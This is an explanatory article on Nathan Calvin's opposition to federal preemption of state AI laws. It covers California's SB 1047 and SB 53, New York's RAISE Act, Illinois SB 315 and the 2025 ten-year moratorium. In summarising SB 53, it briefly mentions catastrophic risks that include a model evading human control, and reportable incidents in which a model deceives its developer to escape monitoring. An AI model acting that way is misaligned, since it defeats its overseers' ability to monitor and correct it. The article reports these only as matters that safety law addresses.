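# Nathan Calvin's opposition to federal preemption of state AI laws

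## Who is Nathan Calvin, and what is federal preemption of state AI laws?

Nathan Calvin is an American lawyer who works on state artificial intelligence (AI) legislation as general counsel and vice president of state affairs at Encode, a small US nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety laws. Federal preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. Since 2025, members of Congress and the White House have tried several times to preempt state AI laws. The best-known attempt was a provision in a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision by a vote of 99 to 1 in July 2025.

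Calvin opposes federal measures that would cancel state AI laws without replacing them with a federal standard. He does not object to federal rules as such, and said in 2024 that good federal rules would be better than state rules.

### Calvin and Encode

Calvin has degrees in law and public policy from Stanford and has worked for the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to a speaker's biography from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. He then became known for his work at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a research organisation concerned with large-scale risks from AI. As its senior policy counsel, he helped shape SB 1047, a California bill on the safety duties and liability of companies that build the most powerful AI models.

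He described that work in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded on 19 August 2024. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, had published a statement of intent and wanted organisations to help him turn it into detailed legislation. The three that did were the Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, now called Encode. Calvin later joined Encode and was its general counsel by August 2025, when OpenAI subpoenaed him during its litigation with Elon Musk.

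Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, when she was 15. It began as a network of student volunteers worried about issues such as biased algorithms in criminal justice, and has since become a professional lobbying group with catastrophic risk among its top priorities. It is very small for the political fights it takes on. In *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, Goldman (2025) counted three full-time employees in October 2025. Revanur, who was still in college, was not one of them.

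Encode's reach comes partly from an unusual feature of California politics that lets outside organisations formally sponsor a bill and take part in negotiations over its text. Encode co-sponsored SB 1047 and then SB 53, the narrower law that followed it. Revanur told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that Encode had also worked to pass the New York and Illinois laws, in states where advocacy groups are seldom so closely involved in the drafting.

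The Berkman Klein biography calls Calvin "a central figure" behind SB 53. The biography advertises a talk by him, so it is likely to be generous, but Encode's sponsorship of the bill is on the legislative record. Calvin's stake in the preemption debate goes beyond principle, because a broad federal statute would cancel laws that he and his employer helped to write.

### How preemption works

The Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution requires judges to apply the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties over any state law that conflicts with them. Preemption follows from that clause and comes in two forms. One is express preemption, in which Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate something. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from regulating airlines' rates, routes or services.

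Preemption is implied when Congress has not stated it but a court infers it. A court may find conflict preemption if a company cannot obey both the state and the federal rule, or if the state rule obstructs what Congress was trying to do. It may find field preemption if Congress meant federal law alone to govern a whole subject, such as the control of airspace.

Courts are reluctant to infer preemption. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), a guide by two supporters of the ten-year proposal, describes a presumption that Congress does not override the states' traditional powers over health and safety unless that is its "clear and manifest" purpose. The guide adds that lawyers dispute whether the presumption applies when a statute expressly preempts state law. Implied preemption has had little application to AI because Congress has enacted no general regime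 for AI developers that a state law could conflict with, so the fight has been over express preemption.

A federal standard can be a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states set a higher one. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins 2025), a Carnegie Endowment history of earlier technologies, describes how Congress has also mixed the two approaches. On food labels, Congress wrote tough national rules that states could enforce but not change. In 1967, it preempted state rules on car emissions but let California, which had regulated them first, seek a waiver.

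In both of those cases, Congress replaced the state rules with a federal rule. A moratorium instead requires states to stop enforcing their laws for a set time, without placing any new federal duty on the companies. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that Congress does not typically preempt state laws in this way. They also point to a constitutional limit. The Supreme Court has held that Congress may not forbid states to legislate in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates the private actors involved.

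Frazier and Thierer reply with precedents from the 1990s. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 removed state barriers to entry, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped discriminatory taxes on online commerce. Congress did not create a new regulatory regime in exchange in either case. The telecommunications example is weaker than it looks because a federal commission already regulated that industry. The tax example is a closer match, though it concerned taxes rather than safety.

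They also reply that a moratorium on AI-specific laws would leave general laws in place, including consumer protection, civil rights and product liability. It is true that AI would not be entirely unregulated, but general laws mostly apply after someone has been harmed, and they do not require developers to publish a safety plan or warn the state about a dangerous model.

Only Congress, or a federal agency using power that Congress has given it by statute, can preempt state law. A president can instruct federal agencies, but an executive order with no statute behind it does not override state law. Calvin made a related point about President Biden's order on AI in the 2024 interview, while explaining why safety rules belonged in a statute. He noted that the order was not a statute, and that the Supreme Court had become wary of executive action without specific legislation to support it. He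 was not discussing preemption, but the same limit applies to a president who wants to remove state rules.

### State laws on particular uses of AI

Most state AI laws address how people use the technology. In 2024, 41 states passed 107 laws relating directly to AI, according to New York University figures that Fu and Phillips-Robins cite. Twenty-two states banned the use of AI to make sexual images of children or of people who had not consented. Seventeen restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure, and three protected a person's likeness or voice. Many of the remaining laws regulated little and instead set up study bodies or funded research.

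State legislators turned to chatbots later, and by the time of SB 53 they had taken up companion chatbots and mental health treatment, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Latham & Watkins noted in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed or vetoed more than a dozen other AI bills in the same season.

Colorado's law on automated decisions is the most ambitious in this group. As passed, it covers systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, a school place or medical care. Developers must document their systems, assess them for bias and take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. Supporters of preemption often cite it. By September 2025, Colorado's legislators had delayed its start to 30 June 2026, and Governor Jared Polis, who had signed it, was asking for changes.

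### State laws on frontier developers

A smaller group of laws applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable and expensive models of their time. Fu and Phillips-Robins, who thought blanket preemption unnecessary in 2025, saw the strongest case for federal rules in regulating these developers, because the market is national and the federal government has expertise that states lack.

SB 1047 was the first serious attempt. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, test for dangerous capabilities, keep the ability to shut the model down, and undergo an annual outside audit. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. A developer that broke these rules would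 have been liable if its model caused such harm. Calvin called the bill "pretty remarkably modest", saying it mostly turned the companies' own voluntary commitments into law.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out large models when smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether a system was used in high-risk settings. He accepted that the state might need to act alone, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He then appointed a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis of SB 53.

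Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning towards it. A company that trains a model above that threshold is a frontier developer, and a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

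The law is about catastrophic risk: a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades human control. The main duties are these:

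- A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". This document describes how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces catastrophic risk, uses outside assessors, protects its models from theft, responds to incidents and manages the risks of models in internal use. The company must review it every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.
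- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, stating such basics as intended uses and restrictions. A large one must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played.
- A large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.
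- Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Such incidents include loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless a test was designed to provoke it.
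- No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. A large one must also give those staff an anonymous internal channel.
- The state attorney general alone can seek civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, and only from large frontier developers.

SB 53 sets no safety standard that models must meet. A company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and the law then requires it to follow what it has published. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, calls this "very light-touch" and lists changes made to soften opposition. The bill dropped independent audits, which were due to start in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Revanur credits Encode with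 saving the coverage of internal use. The analysis shows that industry groups disliked the quarterly summaries, but it doesn't show who kept them in the bill.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the emergency office may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict. The law itself preempts rules on the same subject that California's cities and counties have adopted since the start of 2025, but it sets a statewide standard in their place. In his signing statement, which the Future of Privacy Forum quotes in *California's SB 53*, Newsom justified California's role by citing "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework".

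In 2025, New York's legislature passed a harsher version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, with penalties of up to $30 million and a ban on releasing models that posed unreasonable risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much-changed final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law's framework and transparency report are now identical to California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out. Under the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees the law, and large developers must register with the office and pay its costs.

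Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It requires an annual audit by an independent third party, a provision California had dropped. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) lists the act's reporting deadlines, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes its penalties.

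| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if danger is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

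Lawyers disagree about how consistent the three laws are. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same statutes as substantially harmonised and, in effect, a national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere. The second description fits the texts better for frontier developers. A company that meets the 72-hour deadline and pays for the Illinois audit has met the strictest version of both duties, though it still has to deal with three sets of officials.

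"Patchwork" better describes the state laws on particular uses of AI. Texas legislators began with a bill much like Colorado's, but by June 2025 they had cut it down to little more than a ban on intentionally using AI to violate constitutional rights and a disclosure rule for state agencies.

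## Why does Calvin oppose preemption if he would prefer federal rules?

Calvin answered this most directly in an August 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, about nine months before the moratorium reached Congress. Asked whether rules like those in SB 1047 belonged at the federal level, he said, "I think that would be much better." He added that Congress could override SB 1047 with a uniform national standard at any time, and that he thought this "would be great". He supported a state bill anyway because he did not expect Congress to act soon.

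In 2024, Calvin did not object to preemption itself. He welcomed a uniform federal standard that would invalidate state laws, but he objected to leaving AI without rules while Congress decided what to do. He did not say how strict the federal standard would have to be, and a weak one could invalidate stronger state laws.

He also accepted that states have limits as regulators. An early version of SB 1047 would have created a regulator in California, and the AI company Anthropic had doubted that the state could run it. Calvin thought there were "some fair points" in Anthropic's concern about whether a state could find the money and technical staff.

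### His statements since 2024

Calvin does not appear to have stated the condition so plainly in any later interview. Most of his comments from 2025 and 2026 concern particular bills, and in them he pays more attention to what a federal substitute would require of companies.

In October 2025, Calvin told Goldman about a dispute over SB 53. During negotiations over the bill, OpenAI had written to Governor Newsom's office, asking California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international framework such as the European Union's AI code of practice. Calvin argued that this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from key requirements. Letting one set of commitments satisfy several governments is a common way to reduce duplication, but a voluntary agreement may contain fewer duties than the statute it would replace.

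In spring 2026, the White House was considering an order that would require the government to test and approve models before release. In a Politico article that Encode reposted, Calvin said developers should also keep monitoring and modifying a model after release. He was talking about how to design a federal rule, and the article does not quote him on state law. The Berkman Klein Center advertised his April 2026 Harvard talk as covering "the push against federal preemption", but its notice does not describe his arguments.

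In its 2025 press release against the moratorium, Encode objected that Americans would lose state protections "with no federal safeguards to take their place". The release quotes Adam Billen, then Encode's vice president of public policy, rather than Calvin. But the objection matches what Calvin said in 2024, and nothing he has said since contradicts it.

### Waiting for Congress

His first argument is that Congress acts too slowly. AI capabilities are growing quickly, and legislatures take a year or more to pass a serious bill, so a government that waits for clear proof of danger will act too late. Congress is slower still. Its members have promised a data privacy law for years without passing one, and California went ahead on privacy and green energy while Congress was stalled. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, opposed SB 1047 partly because she thought it was a federal matter.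 Calvin responded that if California waited for Congress, "we might be waiting a very long time".

LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, also had low expectations of a federal deal. When supporters of preemption were trying to attach a moratorium to the annual defence bill, it thought the most likely outcome was that nothing would pass, because polarisation had made legislating harder than ever.

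Calvin did not think executive orders could fill the gap. There were legal doubts about them, and he expected statutory rules to last longer because a new president can withdraw an order. President Trump revoked President Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, five months after the interview. A president cannot revoke a state statute this way, though Congress can preempt it.

The history of data privacy is also a warning for Calvin, because state privacy laws did not lead to a federal one and may have made it less urgent for technology companies. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, published in May 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, described a plan he called "reverse federalism". OpenAI would persuade large states to copy one another's AI safety laws until they amounted to a national standard. Lehane took the model from privacy, where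 technology lobbyists had secured nearly identical laws in many states while Congress passed nothing. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as giveaways, particularly because they prevented people from suing over violations.

Calvin's account of OpenAI's lobbying adds to this worry, because companies that can block a bill in Congress can also weaken one in a state legislature. He told Politico that OpenAI had worked to weaken SB 1047 and SB 53 and had succeeded in weakening New York's law.

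The best evidence on the other side comes from Illinois, where OpenAI endorsed a bill that included independent audits. Calvin said he was pleasantly surprised, because he would have predicted a push to drop the audits and match California and New York. Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* that delay in Washington now favours stricter rules, because each stronger state law raises the minimum that safety campaigners will accept in a federal one. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which backed all three state laws, told Hashim the same thing.

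The Illinois law suggests that state rules can get stricter over time, but not that Congress is any closer to acting. If campaigners demand more in return for preemption, a federal law may become better but less likely to pass, which is a problem for Calvin because he would prefer federal rules.

### One state's market

His second argument is that a state law is worth having even though the technology is national, because AI companies want to offer the same product everywhere and do not want to lose a large state's customers. If such a state sets a condition for doing business there, the companies will probably meet it nationwide. Calvin thought that California's power came more from the size of its market than from the AI companies based there, and that New York, Texas or Florida could do something similar. He saw limits to this leverage, since a company might leave Montana if the state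 asked for too much.

Supporters of preemption object that California's laws can affect people in states like Ohio, who use the same AI models but don't elect California's legislators. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, said on the Lawfare podcast that SB 1047 was an attempt to legislate for all Americans. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, given to a congressional hearing, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that the Constitution gives Congress the lead in protecting trade between states, and that Congress should stop "parochial AI mandates" from reaching beyond the state that passes them.

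Calvin cannot easily deny the premise, since his case for state action depends on it. He can answer that Congress remains free to override California, as he said in 2024. That answer is weaker in practice if he is also right that Congress seldom acts.

How much the objection matters depends on what the state law requires. SB 1047 could have blocked a model's release, so California could have kept a product from people in every state. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. It has not kept any product from people in other states, and they can also read the published safety plans.

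### Proposition 12 and the dormant Commerce Clause

Calvin supported his view of state power with a court case about Proposition 12, which California voters passed in 2018. The law bans the sale in California of pork from pigs confined in very small spaces, wherever the farm is. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so the cost fell mostly on farmers elsewhere. Two trade groups sued under the dormant Commerce Clause, a court doctrine which limits state laws that discriminate against or unduly burden interstate trade, even where Congress has not acted.

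In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, decided in May 2023, the producers accepted that California's Proposition 12 treated in-state and out-of-state farmers alike. All nine Supreme Court justices rejected the producers' first argument, that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states.

The producers' other argument relied on a balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets a court strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. The producers lost this argument five to four, and the five justices in the majority did not all agree on why. Three of them thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objections to cruelty. Four, including two of those three, thought the producers had not alleged a substantial burden on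 interstate trade. The four dissenters would have sent the case back to a lower court to apply the test.

Calvin concluded from the case that a state may regulate the products sold within its borders, even when this affects how companies make them elsewhere. He acknowledged that the decision was close, and that a state law must still be proportionate and not protect local firms from competition. His summary is fair. Six justices, including the dissenters, thought courts could still apply the balancing test in at least some cases like this one, so a company could bring a similar challenge to an AI law.

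The reasoning carries over to AI models only in part. State AI safety laws apply equally to developers from any state, and protecting residents from physical harm is a more familiar reason for a state law than the welfare of animals on farms in other states. But a pork producer can at least partly avoid applying California's rules nationwide by setting aside some pigs for that state. A developer trains a frontier model once for everybody, so a state rule about training or testing affects the whole country.

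*Ross* was also about sales, whereas SB 53 requires reports on the risks of models that a company uses only internally and may never sell. California can defend that requirement on the ground that several leading developers have their headquarters there. New York and Illinois would find that argument harder to make. Calvin saw part of this problem in 2024, when he noted that SB 1047's whistleblower protections would reach only employees based in California, and that a company's location could matter when the state sued before any harm had occurred.

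The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) would draw the line elsewhere. Its paper *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* recommends that states regulate harmful uses of AI within their borders, such as fraud and discrimination, which would leave little room for state laws on how developers build and test models. The firm invests in AI companies and was, in Calvin's view, perhaps the loudest opponent of SB 1047. The paper's division is still workable, because a state can usually show that fraud against its own residents is a local matter.

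The dormant Commerce Clause limits what states may do when Congress has not acted. *Ross* helps a state defend its law against a company's lawsuit under that clause, but it does not prevent Congress from preempting the law. Congress could still override Proposition 12 at any time.

### Compliance costs and the patchwork argument

Calvin's third argument is that the duties cost little to meet. The leading developers had already promised, first to the White House and then at a summit in Seoul, to test for serious risks and protect their models from theft. They also said they could do this and remain at the frontier. A law that holds them to those promises should therefore add little cost. Calvin estimated the cost of complying with SB 1047 at "single-digit percents of the cost of training the model", or roughly $1 million to $9 million for a model at the bill's $100 million threshold. He based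 this on conversations with people who knew the work, so it is an informed guess. SB 53 should cost less, because it has no audit and no new liability for disasters.

The patchwork argument is that companies face the laws of up to fifty states, with different definitions, deadlines and forms, and that their combined cost could slow American AI development even if each law is modest. In Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025), Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, said the country could not have a national competitiveness strategy if companies had to comply with different laws in different states. He spoke for what his firm calls "Little Tech", the start-ups that cannot afford a large legal department.

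OpenAI made a narrower complaint. *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state-level powers* (International Association of Privacy Professionals, 2025) quotes OpenAI lawyer Ben Rossen, who said that differing state privacy laws had become "manageable" because their concepts and provisions were similar. He doubted that AI laws would be as consistent. He counted more than 1,000 AI bills in six months and said a patchwork of frontier rules would be "really damaging".

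The number of bills makes the problem look bigger than it is, since most never pass and few of the ones that pass apply to frontier developers. The frontier laws have also turned out much as Rossen said the privacy laws did, with California, New York and Illinois now requiring largely the same documents. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill about a year after his warning. Hashim took the endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic as a sign that frontier companies do not expect compliance to be burdensome.

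These laws mostly don't apply to small firms. Calvin said that any company spending enough on a model to fall under SB 1047 could pay for safety tests. He took more seriously the concern that the bill could affect start-ups indirectly, because many of them build on models that larger companies such as Meta release for anyone to download and modify. If Meta had to take reasonable care to prevent harm from other people's modified versions, it might stop releasing its best models. Calvin accepted that people raised this in good faith, but replied that the bill would not affect cheaper open models, which were improving every year.

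His cost argument does not apply to state laws on particular uses of AI, such as Colorado's law on automated decisions. The patchwork argument is strongest for those laws, because they can apply to ordinary businesses, they differ more from state to state, and no company had promised in advance to do what they require. So Calvin's figures are a good reason to leave the frontier laws in place, but they have little bearing on whether Congress should make the rules on hiring software uniform.

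Some critics doubt that the industry's main concern is uniformity. *The AI Industry's Revealed Preference for a State Patchwork*, an essay on Substack, argues that companies that truly feared the patchwork would have accepted real federal rules in exchange for preemption. Instead, influential voices in the industry first sought a ten-year ban on state regulation and offered no federal rules in return. The essay acknowledges that views within the industry differ. Its argument is about motive, and a patchwork could be costly even if the people complaining about it would prefer no rules at all.

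### Competition with China

Opponents of state AI laws also argue that regulation would help China. If advanced AI matters for military power, anything that slows American developers could cause the United States to lose its lead. Perault called February 2025 a "Sputnik moment" because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model that rivalled American ones.

Calvin answered an earlier version of this argument in 2024. He noted that some of the people making it also wanted American companies to release their most powerful models openly, which would give China access to them. He also pointed out that China itself regulates AI strictly, and that American companies were already taking the precautions in SB 1047 while leading the field.

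Only the last of these answers does much to rebut the argument about China. Even if some opponents are inconsistent, they may still be right about China. China's rules, as Calvin described them, reflect the government's fear of what a chatbot might say about the regime, so they are weak evidence about the cost of testing for catastrophic risks. The last answer depends on his claim that the duties cost little to meet, which is plausible for SB 53. He conceded that heavier regulation could put the United States at a disadvantage, and that it would then need assurance that other countries would follow.

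The China objection also applies to federal rules, since a federal safety test would take a developer as long as an identical state one. The objection supports preemption only to the extent that complying with several different laws is more burdensome than complying with one, which is the patchwork argument.

### The risk of a backlash

Calvin has also argued that regulating early is in the companies' own interests. In 2024, he said that if the country waited for a horrific catastrophe before regulating, it would probably get regulation "a lot less nuanced and deferential" than SB 1047. He thought the companies opposing the bill were trying to avoid regulation in the near term and misjudging their long-term interests.

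Calvin returned to the idea in *Why is the question no longer whether government regulates AI but how?*, a podcast interview that Encode posted in 2026. He worried that leaving AI completely unregulated would lead to an accident like Chernobyl or Three Mile Island, after which people's tolerance for risk would collapse and policy would "boomerang". He compared safety rules to the brakes and seatbelts that let people drive fast.

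He made the same prediction in both years, but in support of different policies. In 2024, he was defending a bill with audits and liability for disasters. His examples in 2026 were transparency, whistleblower protections and incident reporting, which he said improve safety "without meaningfully increasing restriction". These closely match the contents of SB 53. He also said he was grateful to critics such as Ball for asking how governments might abuse their powers over AI. He thought some regulation was now certain, but that it was still unclear whether people who understood the technology would help design it.

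The nuclear comparison supports half of Calvin's argument, since accidents did turn people against nuclear power. Italians voted against it in a 1987 referendum, the year after Chernobyl, and the country closed its plants. But the federal government had licensed American reactors since the 1950s, and those rules did not spare the industry a backlash after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Utilities were also cancelling orders for new reactors before the accident because of rising costs and weak demand. Calvin's argument therefore works only if light rules such as incident reporting make a disaster less likely, and the frontier laws are too new for anyone to know whether they do.

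## What would the ten-year moratorium have done, and why did it fail?

The moratorium was a single subsection of H.R. 1, the Republican budget bill of 2025. AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025) reproduces the section that contained it, as the House passed it. The section would have given the Department of Commerce $500 million to modernise federal computer systems with commercial AI. Subsection (c) would have barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI, though states could still have passed such laws.

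Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* traces the moratorium idea to a May 2024 blog post by Adam Thierer, who called it a "learning period moratorium". Putting it in a budget bill was attractive because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster.

### The House text

The ban covered AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems that had "entered into interstate commerce". An AI system was any data system, hardware, tool or utility that used AI, even in part. An automated decision system was any process based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produced a score, classification or recommendation to replace or materially influence a human decision. An ordinary credit score could fit that definition.

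The text made exceptions for:

- laws that mainly help people to deploy AI, for example by removing legal obstacles or speeding up permits;
- laws that put no substantive requirement on AI, such as a rule on design, documentation or civil liability, unless federal law imposes the same requirement or a general law applies it equally to comparable systems without AI;
- fees and bonds that are reasonable, reflect costs and treat AI like comparable systems;
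- any provision that carries a criminal penalty, which the House added shortly before it passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

The conditions for exemption were poorly drafted. The word "and" joined the first three, so on a literal reading a general consumer protection law was exempt only if its main purpose was also to promote AI. Frazier and Thierer treated the conditions as separate exceptions, which is probably what the drafters meant. They also expected courts to read any ambiguity narrowly, in the states' favour, though a state would still have had to win that argument in court.

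*Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025) compares the House and early Senate texts with 16 existing state laws. Haykel works for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that campaigned against the moratorium, but accepts that preemption could in principle help start-ups. Haykel judges six of the laws likely to be void, eight possibly void and two unlikely to be affected. Those two governed state agencies' own use of AI. The possibly void laws included a New York law on addictive social media feeds for children and a Texas data privacy law, neither of which seems to have been a target.

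Estimates of the total vary with what counts as an AI law. Stanford researchers counted 131 since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) reported that the consumer group Public Citizen found at least 200 that the ban would have blocked.

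### The Senate versions and the broadband money

The Senate's Byrd rule keeps provisions out of a budget bill if their effect on the budget is incidental to some other aim. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore linked the moratorium to BEAD, a $42.5 billion federal programme that pays for broadband in poorly served areas.

His first version, of 5 June, also dropped the exception for criminal penalties. Haykel described the ban as a condition on broadband money, which a state could in theory turn down. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, pointed out that the ban was in a separate subsection that did not mention BEAD, so it would have bound every state, even those that took no money.

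On 21 June the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd rule, unexpectedly allowed the moratorium to stay in the bill. Four days later the committee published text that called it a "temporary pause" and tied it more closely to BEAD, according to the Center for American Progress. States that complied could share $500 million in new funding.

Senators then argued over how much a state would lose by keeping its AI laws. Cruz said only the new $500 million was at stake, while Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said the whole programme was. She argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the text let the federal government take back money it had already promised to states and attach the moratorium when it promised the money again. Cochrane and Fitzhenry (2025) raised the same problem in *Senate's Rebranded AI Moratorium Is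 Fatally Flawed*, published in the Daily Signal, a conservative outlet.

After the parliamentarian reopened her decision on 26 June, the text was narrowed so that a state risked its share of the $42.5 billion only if it accepted some of the new $500 million. Cruz's claim was then roughly right for states that refused the new money but wrong for those that took it. Cantwell still objected that the commerce secretary could make a state take the new money by refusing to approve its broadband plan until it did.

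The offer would have tempted some states far more than others. Montana and New York were due similar amounts from BEAD, but Obsolete calculated that the money equaled 22 percent of Montana's state budget and only 0.3 percent of New York's. Rich states could have declined most easily, so the Senate version might have left California and New York free to regulate frontier developers, although supporters of preemption complained about those two states more than any others.

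### The five-year compromise

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was one of the moratorium's leading Republican critics. She wanted to protect laws on children's safety and performers' rights, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which bans unauthorised AI imitations of a person's voice or likeness. At the end of June, she and Cruz agreed to shorten the pause to five years and to list laws on both subjects among the general laws that states could keep enforcing.

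The new exemption covered these laws only if they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". Arnold and Bullock (2025) concluded in *The AI Moratorium*, a LawAI commentary, that the amendment would probably fail to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. The ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so its burden on AI is disproportionate almost by definition. They also expected extensive litigation, because any company facing enforcement could probably sue to stop it.

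R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* rejected that reading and predicted the opposite problem, that states would disguise AI rules as general laws. States might well have tried that, but Arnold and Bullock's interpretation fits the wording better. The article does not explain why the phrase about burdens was included if not to limit the exemption.

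### Three laws under the moratorium

Virginia's Synthetic Digital Content Act of 2025 makes it a crime to use synthetic content, including deepfakes, for fraud or defamation, and lets the people depicted sue for damages. The House text would have left the criminal provisions in force. Haykel thought it might have blocked the lawsuits, depending on whether the technology for making such content fell within the bill's definitions. It was also unclear whether the bill would have blocked a Wisconsin law on synthetic media in political advertising, because a court might have decided that the law regulated what AI produces rather than AI itself.

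The Senate's version also put state criminal laws at risk. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) gives the example of a Utah statute that extends the definition of child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images. The compromise exempted laws on such material, but they were still subject to the condition about burdens.

Haykel rated Colorado's AI Act as likely to be void, and there was little room for dispute because its duties apply only to companies that develop or use AI, not to those making the same decisions without it. *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, a release from Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee, listed it among the laws that the compromise would still block. Supporters of the moratorium did not deny such effects, but replied that Colorado could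 still enforce its ordinary discrimination laws against a company that used AI. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, supported the moratorium.

The House text would almost certainly have stopped California from enforcing SB 53, its frontier safety law, which was still a bill at the time. Haykel's paper does not discuss SB 53, but it concludes that both chambers' texts would curb laws imposing design, documentation or performance requirements on frontier AI, and it names SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act. SB 53's central duties, to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, are documentation requirements that apply only to AI developers.

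Other parts of SB 53 might have survived. California could have argued that the rule against punishing whistleblowers regulates employers rather than models. The duty to report on models in internal use might also have fallen outside the moratorium, since a model that a company never sells may not have "entered into interstate commerce". No court had to decide either point. Under the later Senate text, California could also have kept the whole law by refusing the new broadband money, unless Cantwell was right that the commerce secretary could force the state to take the money.

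### The case for a pause

Supporters wanted to prevent a patchwork of state AI laws before it formed. Frazier and Thierer argued that if New York enacted the RAISE Act and Illinois enacted a pending safety bill, developers would face two sets of reporting requirements and regular outside audits, and the costs would add up quickly for smaller laboratories and start-ups. During the ten years, Congress could still have passed federal AI rules, and federal agencies could have kept applying existing laws.

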